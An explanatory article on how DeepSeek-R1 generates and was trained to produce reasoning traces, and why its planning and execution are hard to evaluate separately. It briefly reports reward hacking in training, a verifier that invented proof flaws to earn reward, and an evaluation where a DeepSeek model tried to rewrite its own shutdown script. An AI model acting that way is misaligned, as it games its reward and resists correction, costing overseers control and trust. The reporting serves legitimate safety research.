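# Why planning and execution are hard to evaluate in open reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1

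## How DeepSeek-R1 produces an answer, and what its release makes public

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning its developers trained it to reason at length in writing before it gives an answer. This written reasoning is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. On a hard maths problem, a trace can run to thousands of words, and it reads much like a person thinking aloud, with false starts, second thoughts and repeated calculations. R1 is also open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A model can be open-weight even if its training data and code are not public.

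Outsiders can read R1's reasoning trace and download its parameters, but these do not fully show how the model works. The trace appears to show planning (choosing which steps to take towards a goal and in what order) and execution (carrying out a chosen step, such as a calculation or a lookup). However, R1 has no separate planning component whose output one could inspect, and nothing guarantees that the printed reasoning produced the answer. Both problems result from how the model generates text and what its training rewarded.

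### One question, from prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. Software splits the user's question into tokens and feeds them to the network, which runs once and computes a probability for every possible next token. Each run is called a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get a probability of 0.97, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A trace of 6,000 tokens takes about 6,000 forward passes, and only the text so far and the activations already computed from it carry over from one pass to the next.

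The program divides the network's raw score for each token by a setting called the temperature, T, before turning the scores into probabilities. A lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be drawn. If two tokens have raw scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and 0.81 and 0.19 at 0.7.

Because of this random draw, the same question can produce different traces and different answers, and any single trace is only one of many the model could have produced. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports how R1-Zero, a related experimental model, scored on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians. Single attempts were right 77.9% of the time on average. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

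The paper prints a full example from R1's training data, in the format R1 uses. For each whole number n, the question defines S_n as the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + a_k²) for k from 1 to n, where the a_k are positive numbers that add up to 17. Exactly one n makes S_n a whole number, and the task is to find it.

The response opens with the first of two "think tags", which mark the start and end of the trace. The trace restates the problem and identifies each term as the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle. It describes the terms as a staircase of segments from (0, 0) to (17, n²) and suggests that the whole path might be treated as a single straight line. After an objection that the number of segments is fixed, it switches to Lagrange multipliers, a standard calculus method for minimising something under a constraint. Half a page of algebra gives S_n = √(n⁴ + 289). The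 next line is "Wait, that seems too simplified," and the trace goes over the steps again. It then looks for whole numbers m and n with (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289, finds that only the factors 1 and 289 work, and gets m = 145 and n = 12. Finally, it puts 12 back into the formula as a check. A tidy solution follows the second think tag and gives the answer, 12. This solution includes the triangles and the Lagrange multipliers but leaves out the straight-line idea.

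Yet the straight line is the quick way to solve the problem. The distance from (0, 0) to (17, n²) is √(17² + n⁴), or √(289 + n⁴), so the idea the trace drops leads directly to the formula the algebra reaches half a page later. The dropped idea may have guided the algebra, or the model may have done the algebra independently of it. The model may also have recalled a solution, since the problem is from the 1991 AIME and worked solutions have been online for many years. The text is consistent with all three explanations, and it also mixes choosing a method with carrying it out from one sentence to the next.

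### How DeepSeek trained the model

R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a December 2024 model with 671 billion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only part of its network, about 37 billion parameters, to process each token. DeepSeek had trained it to predict the next token on 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English text. Guo and colleagues write that this text included a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model had already been trained on many examples of written-out reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1's reasoning may therefore not have emerged from trial and error alone, as is sometimes claimed.

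The team next trained R1-Zero by trial and error. They gave the base model a short template asking for reasoning first and an answer second, each inside its own tags. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score gave equal weight to accuracy and format. For accuracy, a maths answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, and code had to pass test cases. For format, the reasoning had to be inside the think tags. Neither part measured the quality of the reasoning. The team avoided using neural networks as judges for these tasks because, in their experience, large-scale training leads to reward hacking, where a model finds outputs that the judge scores highly but that don't do the task. They also left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is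 hard to check automatically.

The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the current model writes a group of complete outputs, and output i receives a reward r_i. GRPO converts each reward into an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If only the first output in a group of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The right output gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the first output more probable and the other three less probable. With two right answers out of four, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a right output gets a larger advantage when right outputs are rarer. If all four are right, or all four wrong,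 every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A format reward that all four outputs earn cancels out because it raises the mean by the same amount. The actual groups had 16 outputs, where a single right output gets an advantage of about 3.87.

The size of each adjustment depends on a ratio ρ_i, the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. GRPO maximises the group average of

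min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · KL

The clip function limits ρ_i, so making a good output more than 1 + ε times as probable as before adds nothing to the objective. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1 proper, the team set ε to 10 and β to 0.001, values that constrain the model only loosely.

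A_i is a single number for a whole output, which is the most important point here for anyone hoping to read plans from a trace. Had the S_n trace come up in this training, the same A_i would have applied to the dropped straight line, the recheck and the decisive factorisation. Over thousands of questions, habits that tend to precede right answers do become more common, which is presumably how rechecking spread. But the procedure never marks a step as a good choice of method or a correct calculation, and a trace with a blunder in the middle earns full marks if the final answer is right.

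An alternative method uses a second network, called a value model, to estimate the eventual reward from a partial output. Guo and colleagues explain that they didn't use one because it takes a lot of computation and because the reward is harder to estimate in long traces, where the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at first. An outside evaluator who wants to grade a partial trace faces the same difficulty.

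The method raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The model's outputs grew steadily longer, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in passages of reflection. But the traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

R1 itself was DeepSeek's attempt to fix that, and it went back to V3-Base and through four further stages.

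In the first training stage, the base model learned to imitate a few thousand "cold-start" examples. To make them, DeepSeek sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those that were readable and ended in a correct answer. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

The model then went through a round of reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, but with an extra reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. This reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but the team kept it because it made the traces more readable.

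In the third stage the team used the resulting model to generate a much larger training set, keeping only correct responses and filtering out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The team then added material on writing, translation and general questions, which brought the set to 804,745 examples, about three quarters of them mathematics or code.

The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Rule-based rewards still covered reasoning tasks, while neural reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests. Preference-based rewards were used only in the final 400 steps, because longer exposure led to reward hacking. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that such rewards were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

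Guo and colleagues' checkpoint scores show what each stage improved. IF-Eval measures how often responses follow every explicit instruction in a prompt.

| Checkpoint | Most recent training | AIME 2024 (%) | IF-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold-start examples | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with language reward | 74.0 | 72.0 |
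| R1 Dev3 | About 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 |

Training the model to write presentable traces lowered its AIME score by almost 19 points, and the remaining training stages recovered them. R1 ended up less than two points above R1-Zero in competition maths, so the longer pipeline mostly improved how well the model follows instructions and how much people like its writing.

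The voice of an R1 trace is therefore partly a product decision. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", because the team thought users would find that more engaging. The paper warns that this style may elicit "unwarranted trust" and that the vivid patterns mainly reflect heuristics that DeepSeek engineered. Training also influenced the content of traces somewhat, because the harmlessness score covered the trace as well as the final summary. The helpfulness score covered only the summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

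### What is public, and three meanings of "black box"

DeepSeek published R1's weights, and the model prints its traces in full. DeepSeek also described its method in unusual detail, and a revised version of the paper passed peer review and appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. For the training data, it released only counts, descriptions and a few samples, not the 14.8 trillion tokens or the complete set of 800,000 examples.

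People call language models black boxes for at least three different reasons, and R1 gets a different verdict on each.

One complaint about OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built R1 to match, is that users could see only a summary of its reasoning trace. R1 is open in this respect because users can read every token it generates.

Another complaint is that the weights are uninterpretable. Researchers who download R1 get its 671 billion parameters and can record every activation. This lets them investigate what the model computes, but the release doesn't explain it. In this respect, R1 is about as opaque to them as a closed model is to its own developer.

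R1's training data is not public, so when R1 solves a problem with an elegant plan, outsiders can't check whether the plan was new or appeared in the training data. The S_n problem is one example. By contrast, when the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 Think in November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, it published the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. Researchers can therefore look for a given problem in the data or watch a behaviour develop over training, although Olmo's weights are just as hard to interpret as R1's. R1 fully offers only the first of the three kinds of openness.

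R1's size is also a practical obstacle. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone take up about 671 gigabytes, far more than a single graphics processor holds. Many laboratories therefore work on distilled models, which are smaller networks trained on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek released six of these with R1, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for instance, is a Qwen network trained to write the way R1 does, so findings about its activations may not hold for R1.

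### The models that followed, and the new rules on releasing weights

R1 is still the most studied open reasoning model, but it is no longer close to the best. DeepSeek's list of releases (2026) includes an updated R1 (R1-0528) in May 2025, V3.1 and V3.2 later that year, and an open-weight preview of V4 in April 2026. The name "R1" can therefore refer to either of two sets of weights. Other developers also released open-weight reasoning models in 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

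DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026, and *Introducing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) places it ahead of the larger V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, and DeepSeek offers the weights on its download page under the permissive MIT licence. Unlike R1, it uses 8 billion active parameters to process input and 16 billion to produce output. Tools built to read R1's activations will probably need some changes to work with V4.1-Flash.

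DeepSeek may not make all its future models downloadable. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company remains committed to open weights but will now approve hosted services and weight releases separately. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It then assigns the model to one of three tiers.

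- **L1:** the model is weaker than the best open-weight model in the area. DeepSeek can release the weights under its standard procedures.
- **L2:** the model matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the closed leaders. Release requires an analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, and approval from an ethics committee of at least seven members.
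- **L3:** the model reaches the level of the closed leaders in any of the areas. DeepSeek will release the weights only if the analysis documents a safety margin below the critical thresholds, and the committee must again approve.

The tests without guardrails are included because DeepSeek's weights do not come with the filters used in its own service. In an evaluation by the safety organisation Concordia AI, published in late November, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, identifies the model as V4-Pro-0813 and reports that DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation. Researchers reporting a result about "DeepSeek V4" therefore need to specify whether they ran the weights themselves or used the company's service.

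Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek's policy distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is also inclined to. Test scores can establish the ability, but establishing the inclination requires finding out what the model is aiming at when it acts. A reasoning trace is reliable evidence of that aim only if it reflects what drove the behaviour.

ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses for top-tier models. It also expects that DeepSeek could offer its most capable future models only through its hosted service. Outside researchers could then study those models only through the text DeepSeek chose to return, and would have to use older or weaker models for any method that needs activations.

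## Why planning and execution are hard to separate in a single generation

Even with full access to a model's weights and traces, a researcher still has to work out which part of the output is the plan. This is easy in AI systems where one program, the planner, writes a list of steps and another, the executor, carries them out. A person can read the plan before the executor starts and, if the answer is wrong, check the plan against the problem and the work against the plan. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026), for instance, a language model solves maths problems with the help of a plan written beforehand. Because the plan was a separate text, 169 failures could be sorted by cause. In 59% the plan was right and the arithmetic wrong, in 16% the plan was wrong, and the rest had formatting faults or no readable answer.

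R1 plans and executes in the same generation, and nothing inside its think tags marks where choosing a method stops and carrying it out starts. A sentence like "Treat the three friends as one block, so there are 5! = 120 arrangements" does both. Anyone who wants to evaluate R1's planning must first decide which words count as the plan, and two careful readers may decide differently.

### One accuracy score, two unknowns

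The usual measure of a reasoning model is the share of questions it gets right. Suppose that a right answer needs both a good plan and a correct execution of it. Let P be the probability that the model's plan is good, and E the probability that it carries out a good plan correctly. Its accuracy is then

A = P × E

A model that scores 60% could plan correctly 60% of the time and execute those plans perfectly (0.6 × 1), plan perfectly and execute 60% of its plans correctly (1 × 0.6), or plan correctly 75% of the time and execute 80% of those plans correctly (0.75 × 0.8). These models need different fixes. A calculator might fix the second but do nothing for the first. Accuracy (A) alone can't distinguish them because it gives only one equation, A = P × E, for two unknowns, the planning rate P and the execution rate E. Asking more questions measures A more precisely but doesn't add a second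 equation.

Planning and execution are even harder to separate in real traces. A bad plan sometimes leads to a right answer by luck, and how often this happens is a third unknown. If a strange result makes the model switch methods halfway through, P no longer describes a single plan.

The solution is to measure one factor separately. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this for school word problems in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* One problem is to find how much Weng earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. The researchers asked models for the answer, which is 10. In separate tests, they asked only for the expression, 12 × (50/60), or supplied the expression and asked for its value. Another version replaced the numbers with letters, so the correct response was x × (y/60).

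When Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters answered without written reasoning, they made fewer errors in setting up the problems than in calculating. Letting four of the larger models reason in writing raised their average accuracy by 58.7 percentage points on pure calculation but only 6.7 points on setting up problems with letters. Low scores on the original questions therefore mostly reflected weak execution.

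This worked because the plan for a word problem is a short expression that researchers can ask for by itself. The models were not reasoning models, and planning is harder to separate from execution in competition problems. Often nobody can tell whether a method works without trying it, and a model asked only for a plan may give a different one from the plan it would follow when solving the problem.

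Another option is to check the intermediate results. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) generates engineering problems from code that also computes every intermediate quantity. In the current version, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 98.8% on final answers and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 98.7%. A program then rechecked the arithmetic shown in their correct answers and flagged at least one error in 0.6% of DeepSeek's and 14.3% of Claude's. A domain expert reviewed 189 such flags across the models and confirmed that 171 were real errors.

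Wrong answers also contained much correct work. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still included 46% to 59% of the intermediate quantities in the reference solution. Domain experts attributed most wrong answers to calculation errors, though conceptual errors were more common on the harder problems.

These checks have two limits that matter for R1. They cover only the solution a model presents, not any separate reasoning trace, and they miss many flawed steps. In a validation study on other models, the arithmetic check and a language-model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct answers.

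### What a reward for the right answer leaves ungraded

The reward that trained R1 to reason, like the accuracy score, does not distinguish planning errors from execution errors. *CAPO* (2025) compares two wrong responses to one problem. One has the right central idea but makes an off-by-one error at the end, while the other uses an irrelevant strategy from the start. A reward that only checks the final answer penalises both equally. *InT* (2026) describes the general problem of working out how much each intermediate step contributed to the outcome, which researchers call credit assignment.

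Right answers are ambiguous too, because they can follow either from sound reasoning throughout or from an error that the model later repaired. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) puts this in mathematical form. After each step the reasoning is in one of two states, G (good) or B (bad), and a matrix M_j holds the probabilities of moving between them at step j. The reasoning starts in G, and the probability of a right answer after T steps is a sum over every sequence of states that ends in G:

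p(right) = Σ M_1[G, z_1] · M_2[z_1, z_2] · … · M_T[z_(T−1), G]

Two models can have the same accuracy even if one makes more errors in its reasoning. In a hypothetical two-step problem, the first model has a 10% chance of spoiling good reasoning at each step and a 30% chance of repairing bad reasoning, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The second model spoils good reasoning 20% of the time but always repairs it at the next step, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84. The reasoning contains an error in about 4% of the first model's correct answers and about 24% of the second's.

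DeepSeek's own researchers call the final-answer reward an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, since a model can reach the right answer through "flawed logic or fortunate errors" (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). They trained a verifier, a model that reads a whole proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while inventing the flaws, so they trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed. With that check in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

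The team also found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to label it correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. This is a reason to be careful with the self-checks in R1's traces, although R1 is a different model with different training.

A finished proof can be rigorous and show no sign of how the model found it, so grading the proof does not grade the planning behind it. Rewarding individual steps comes closer, but a grader can mark a step wrong without establishing whether the model chose the wrong step or carried out the right one badly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that step-level rewards are harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier to exploit if designers specify them badly.

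### Where a plan could be

The argument so far has assumed that a plan exists. The plan may be in the written sentences of the trace, or it may be in the model's activations, whether or not the trace mentions it. But there may be no plan, because the model generates each step afresh from the text so far. Even a long, orderly solution could arise this way, just as a walker who always takes the steepest uphill step may reach the summit by a sensible-looking route without having chosen one.

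*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls a plan explicit if it is part of the model's output and implicit if it is part of the hidden activations. Implicit planning has two parts. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a later word before reaching it. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. A researcher needs evidence of both to show implicit planning, because information can be present in the activations without affecting the output.

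Different evidence would favour each of the three:

- For a written plan, later steps should follow the stated strategy, and replacing the statement with a different one should change those steps. It isn't enough that the sentence "I'll use Lagrange multipliers" comes before some Lagrange multipliers, since the same activations could have produced both.
- For a latent plan, one held in the activations, researchers should be able to detect the later output before the text gives it away. Altering the representation should then change both the output and the words leading up to it.
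- If the model decides each step afresh, its activations should say little about anything beyond the next step or so, and what they do contain should change as the text changes. This is the hardest case to establish, because a failed search may only mean that the search was poor.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for the step-by-step view. The researchers studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the test tasks. They tried to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the length of the trace using probes, which are small classifiers trained on the models' activations.

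In one task, the model must say whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Until Qwen3-32B had counted the last digit, its probe gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5, no better than guessing, but the probability then jumped to 0.94. On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probes found some hint of the answer within the first few tokens. On almost every task, however, these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers without reasoning, so the team doubts that they came from a worked-out plan.

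The counting result shows that the model had not worked out the answer in advance, but not that it lacked a plan. A person who counts digits one by one has a plan, but doesn't know the result until the end. In fact, the probes on the 7-billion-parameter model could predict further ahead in the text on structured tasks like this one. Predictions of trace length bear more directly on planning. They were unreliable on most tasks, and the main exceptions were tasks where trace length tracks question length.

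The amount of planning that fits into one forward pass also seems limited. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Yi Xu (2026) trained and tested models on finding paths through graphs, a task in which the number of steps a model must look ahead can be adjusted. The models were not allowed to write out any working. Tiny networks trained from scratch discovered strategies with up to three steps of lookahead. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt. A strategy that a model had learned from problems of at most five steps also worked on problems of up to eight. So even inside the network, the limit on discovering a plan differed from the limit on carrying it out.

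If similar limits apply to R1, a long plan, such as a complete plan for a long proof, probably has to appear at least partly in the trace. But R1 could still plan the next few moves without writing them down. A trace takes thousands of forward passes, and the model could make a short latent plan in one pass, write a little, and make another plan in a later pass.

Nainani and Watts (2025) found in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, switched between planning and improvising across similar programming problems, and sometimes from one token to the next. If R1 does the same, there may be no single answer to whether it plans.

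Random sampling adds to the difficulty because R1 has a distribution over plans for a problem, and a single trace shows only one of them. For example, R1 might use one method in 70 of 100 attempts and another in the remaining 30. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is inadequate for any claim about causes. To know whether a sentence about method led to the answer, we need to know how often the model reaches that answer without the sentence, which a single trace can't show. The researchers tested four models on this point, including R1-0528.

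### How R1's traces are organised

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, studied the full 671-billion-parameter R1 model soon after its release. They read its reasoning traces by hand, looking for recurring parts, and settled on four stages.

One example is a school problem: a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, so how many bolts does it take in total? The trace begins with a *problem definition*, which restates the question and ends with what needs to be found. The *bloom cycle* then breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer, here 2 + 1 = 3. *Reconstruction cycles* follow, which reconsider something from the bloom cycle and often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively". In this trace they check whether "half that much" could refer to something other than the blue fibre, conclude that it can't, and repeat the check.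 The *final decision* expresses confidence and gives the answer, 3.

Marjanović and colleagues compare this with accounts of human problem solving, which list planning as one stage and "execution and monitoring" as the next. They found no such sequence in R1 and write that it "plans as it executes". In the bloom cycle, R1 identifies a subtask, solves it at once and moves on to another. This fits the argument about identifiability, since the stage that contains most of the planning also contains most of the initial calculation. However, the finding is only about the text R1 produces, and a model could hold a plan in its activations and still write this way.

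To test the taxonomy, the team had GPT-4o tag 400 traces, 100 each from mathematics, questions with accurate or misleading background information, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests. GPT-4o received written rules and three hand-tagged examples for each question, and the researchers inspected its work. Problem definitions and final decisions took up about the same amount of text in every task, and the tasks differed mainly in their reconstruction cycles. In mathematics the bloom cycle was usually the longest, and later cycles tended to shrink, though longer ones occasionally appeared.

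The 400 tagged traces are weaker evidence for the four stages than a sample of that size would normally be. The instructions to GPT-4o said that each trace has exactly one problem definition, one bloom cycle and one final decision, so a trace with a different structure would have received much the same tags. The lengths of the stages are more informative, because the instructions didn't fix them. There was also no tag for planning or for execution, so these labels can't be used to separate the two. Later labelling schemes use finer categories, some of which are meant to make that distinction.

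The stages' resemblance to human thinking calls for similar caution. Marjanović and colleagues note that human-like patterns may come from DeepSeek's curation of the training data rather than from R1 learning to reason this way on its own. The rewritten cold-start examples are an obvious possible source. A phrase like "Hmm, let me think again" could be a stylistic habit, a cue that makes the model recheck its work, or both.

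### The round table

A harder example from the same study shows how planning and calculation mix. Eight people sit at a round table, and three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. How many seatings allow this, if rotations of the same seating count as one?

The standard solution treats the three friends as one block, so the block and the five other people make six units to arrange. There are (n − 1)! ways to arrange n units around a table, which gives 5! = 120 for six units. The friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders within their block, so there are 120 × 6 = 720 arrangements.

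R1's trace reaches an answer in what the researchers call its "bloom cycle" and then continues for at least 20 more cycles.

| Part of the trace | Choice of approach | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom cycle | Treat the three friends as a block | 120 × 6 | 720 |
| Cycle 2, "rebloom" | Fix Pierre's seat to remove rotations | 2 × 5! | 240 |
| Cycle 13, "rumination" | Fix a person's seat again | 2! × 5! | 240 |
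| Cycle 18, "abandonment" | Try a formula with (n − 1)!/n | None | None |
| Cycle 20, "rebloom" | Fix Pierre, with Rosa and Thomas on either side | 2 × 2 × 120 | 480 |

Fixing Pierre's seat is a valid method. Pierre can be at the left end of the group, in the middle or at the right end, and Rosa and Thomas can swap places in each case. That gives 3 × 2 = 6 arrangements of the friends, and 6 × 5! is 720 again. The trace gets 240 because it counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle. Cycle 20 makes this assumption explicit by putting Rosa and Thomas on either side of him. It then appears to count their two possible orders twice, which turns 240 into 480.

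Annotators could disagree about whether the 240 is a planning error or an execution error. One could say that the model had a sound plan, to fix a seat, but carried it out badly by forgetting two of the three cases. Another could say that the model planned to put Pierre in the middle, which was wrong, and then carried out that plan without error. Both descriptions fit the text. A program that rechecks arithmetic can't settle which one is right, because every multiplication in the table is correct.

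The results also affect the planning. After the trace reaches 240, which conflicts with 720, the later cycles go back and forth over which is right. In a system with a separate planner, a bad intermediate result would leave the original plan intact for inspection. Here the false 240 becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next idea. If cycle 2 had included all three positions for Pierre, the two methods would have agreed and the trace might have ended there, so the apparent indecision about method may come from a single miscount.

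The final answer shows none of this. A grader would mark 720 right and 240 or 480 wrong, and either way would not learn that the method was sound but included a miscount.

### Rumination, and whether other models do it

Marjanović and colleagues use the word *rumination* for R1's habit of going back over ideas it has already examined, like cycle 13 above. They measured it in two ways. One is the share of five-word sequences in a trace that are repeats. The other is lexical diversity, which falls as a text uses fewer different words:

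H_norm = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

Here N is the number of words in the trace, and p(w) is the share of them that are the word w. A trace of eight different words has a value of 1. A trace of four different words, each used twice, has a value of 2/3, because the numerator is 2 and the denominator, log₂ 8, is 3.

On harder maths problems, repetition rose and diversity fell. There was also some sign that wrong traces were more repetitive than right ones. But these measures detect repeated wording, and checking an equation properly also involves writing it out again, so they can't distinguish a useful check from repetition that makes no progress. R1's own statements don't help much either, because its traces often express confidence in a result and then re-examine it anyway.

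The team sampled 50 traces for each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME and grouped each problem's traces by length. On average, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. Because the comparison is within problems, differences in difficulty can't explain the fall. But a trace may run long because it has already gone wrong, so the extra length could be a symptom of the error more than a cause.

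The researchers suggest that long traces fail in two ways. In their first example, a geometry problem about circles inside a triangle, R1 never finds a workable approach. It tries one formula after another, writes that it is "truly stuck" and guesses 541, when the right answer is 197. In the second, R1 correctly multiplies 420,107,355 by 931,062,128 to get 391,146,047,934,751,440, but while checking the result it loses track of how to line up two partial sums. It eventually joins their digits together instead of adding them, and returns a number with 21 digits instead of 18.

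The circle problem looks like a failure of planning and the multiplication like a failure of execution, but a benchmark would score both as zero. Even the multiplication isn't clearly just a failure of execution. The addition error only mattered because the model went back to check a correct result and then used the check's answer instead.

The study later added two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3's traces had the same four stages as R1's, but they were longer, and the bloom cycle took up a larger share of them. The traces of gpt-oss were much shorter and lacked the reconstruction cycles. When asked for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0), where f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2), both models reached 14/3. Qwen3 recalculated each value and the sum before settling on that answer. gpt-oss wrote that it would evaluate the function at the three points, did so, added the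 results and stopped.

In all three models, accuracy rose and then fell with length. But "bloom, then reconstruct" describes how R1 and Qwen3 write, not how reasoning models write in general. On this easy problem, the plan is also easiest to identify in the gpt-oss trace, where it is a single sentence at the top, followed by the calculation.

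## Turning traces into labelled steps, graphs and search trees

Some researchers divide traces into smaller pieces than the four stages used by Marjanović and colleagues. They label what each piece does and record which pieces depend on which. These methods need only the text, so they work on any model that shows its full trace, even one available only through a hosted service.

### Where one step ends

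A researcher first has to decide how long a step is. A single token is too short to have a role of its own, since "12" could belong to a plan, a calculation or a check. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) uses sentences, which are less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. Its 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence.

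Some sentences still have two roles. "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" contains the result of a calculation and a plan to check it. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits such sentences between the clauses. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) cuts at line breaks instead. A program can do that instantly while the model is still writing, but a line may contain several sentences with different roles.

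These choices make results hard to compare. *REASONINGFLOW* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same scheme, divided 30 traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview by hand and classed 24.0% of the pieces as planning. In *Thought Anchors* the figure was 15.5%. The two papers used different models, problems and segmentation, so neither figure can be taken as the share of planning in reasoning traces generally.

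### Eight kinds of sentence

Bogdan and colleagues sorted sentences into eight categories. Four of them covered most of the text, and the paper illustrates them with the area of a circle:

| Category | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Active computation | "Substituting r = 5: A = π × 5² = 25π" | 32.7% |
| Fact retrieval | "The formula for the area of a circle is A = πr²" | 20.1% |
| Plan generation | "I'll solve this by applying the area formula" | 15.5% |
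| Uncertainty management | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" | 14.0% |

The others are problem setup (2.4%), final answer emission (0.7%), result consolidation and self-checking.

The planning share depends on whether uncertainty management counts as planning. That category includes backtracking, and the labelling instructions also put "proposing alternative plans" there. Plan generation alone makes up 15.5%, and adding all of uncertainty management raises the planning share to 29.5%. Computation and retrieval, which could be counted as execution, make up 52.8%.

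GPT-4o labelled the traces. It received each whole trace as a list of sentences, with instructions to give every sentence one or more labels and to list the earlier sentences it depends on. A sentence may deserve two labels, but the analysis uses only one. Because GPT-4o sees how the trace ends, it can label a passing remark as a plan because the model later acted on it. The instructions also required a path from earlier sentences to the final answer, so a connected set of dependencies is poor evidence that the trace itself is coherent.

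Human annotators also disagree, even when they are careful. For *ReasoningFlow*, four of its authors labelled 31 traces, with two people working independently on each. They agreed closely on the type of step, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.885, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But one annotator labelled a sentence saying that "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X" as reasoning and another labelled it as planning, which is the distinction an evaluator of planning needs. The score also doesn't measure disagreement about where steps begin and end, because everyone worked from one person's segmentation.

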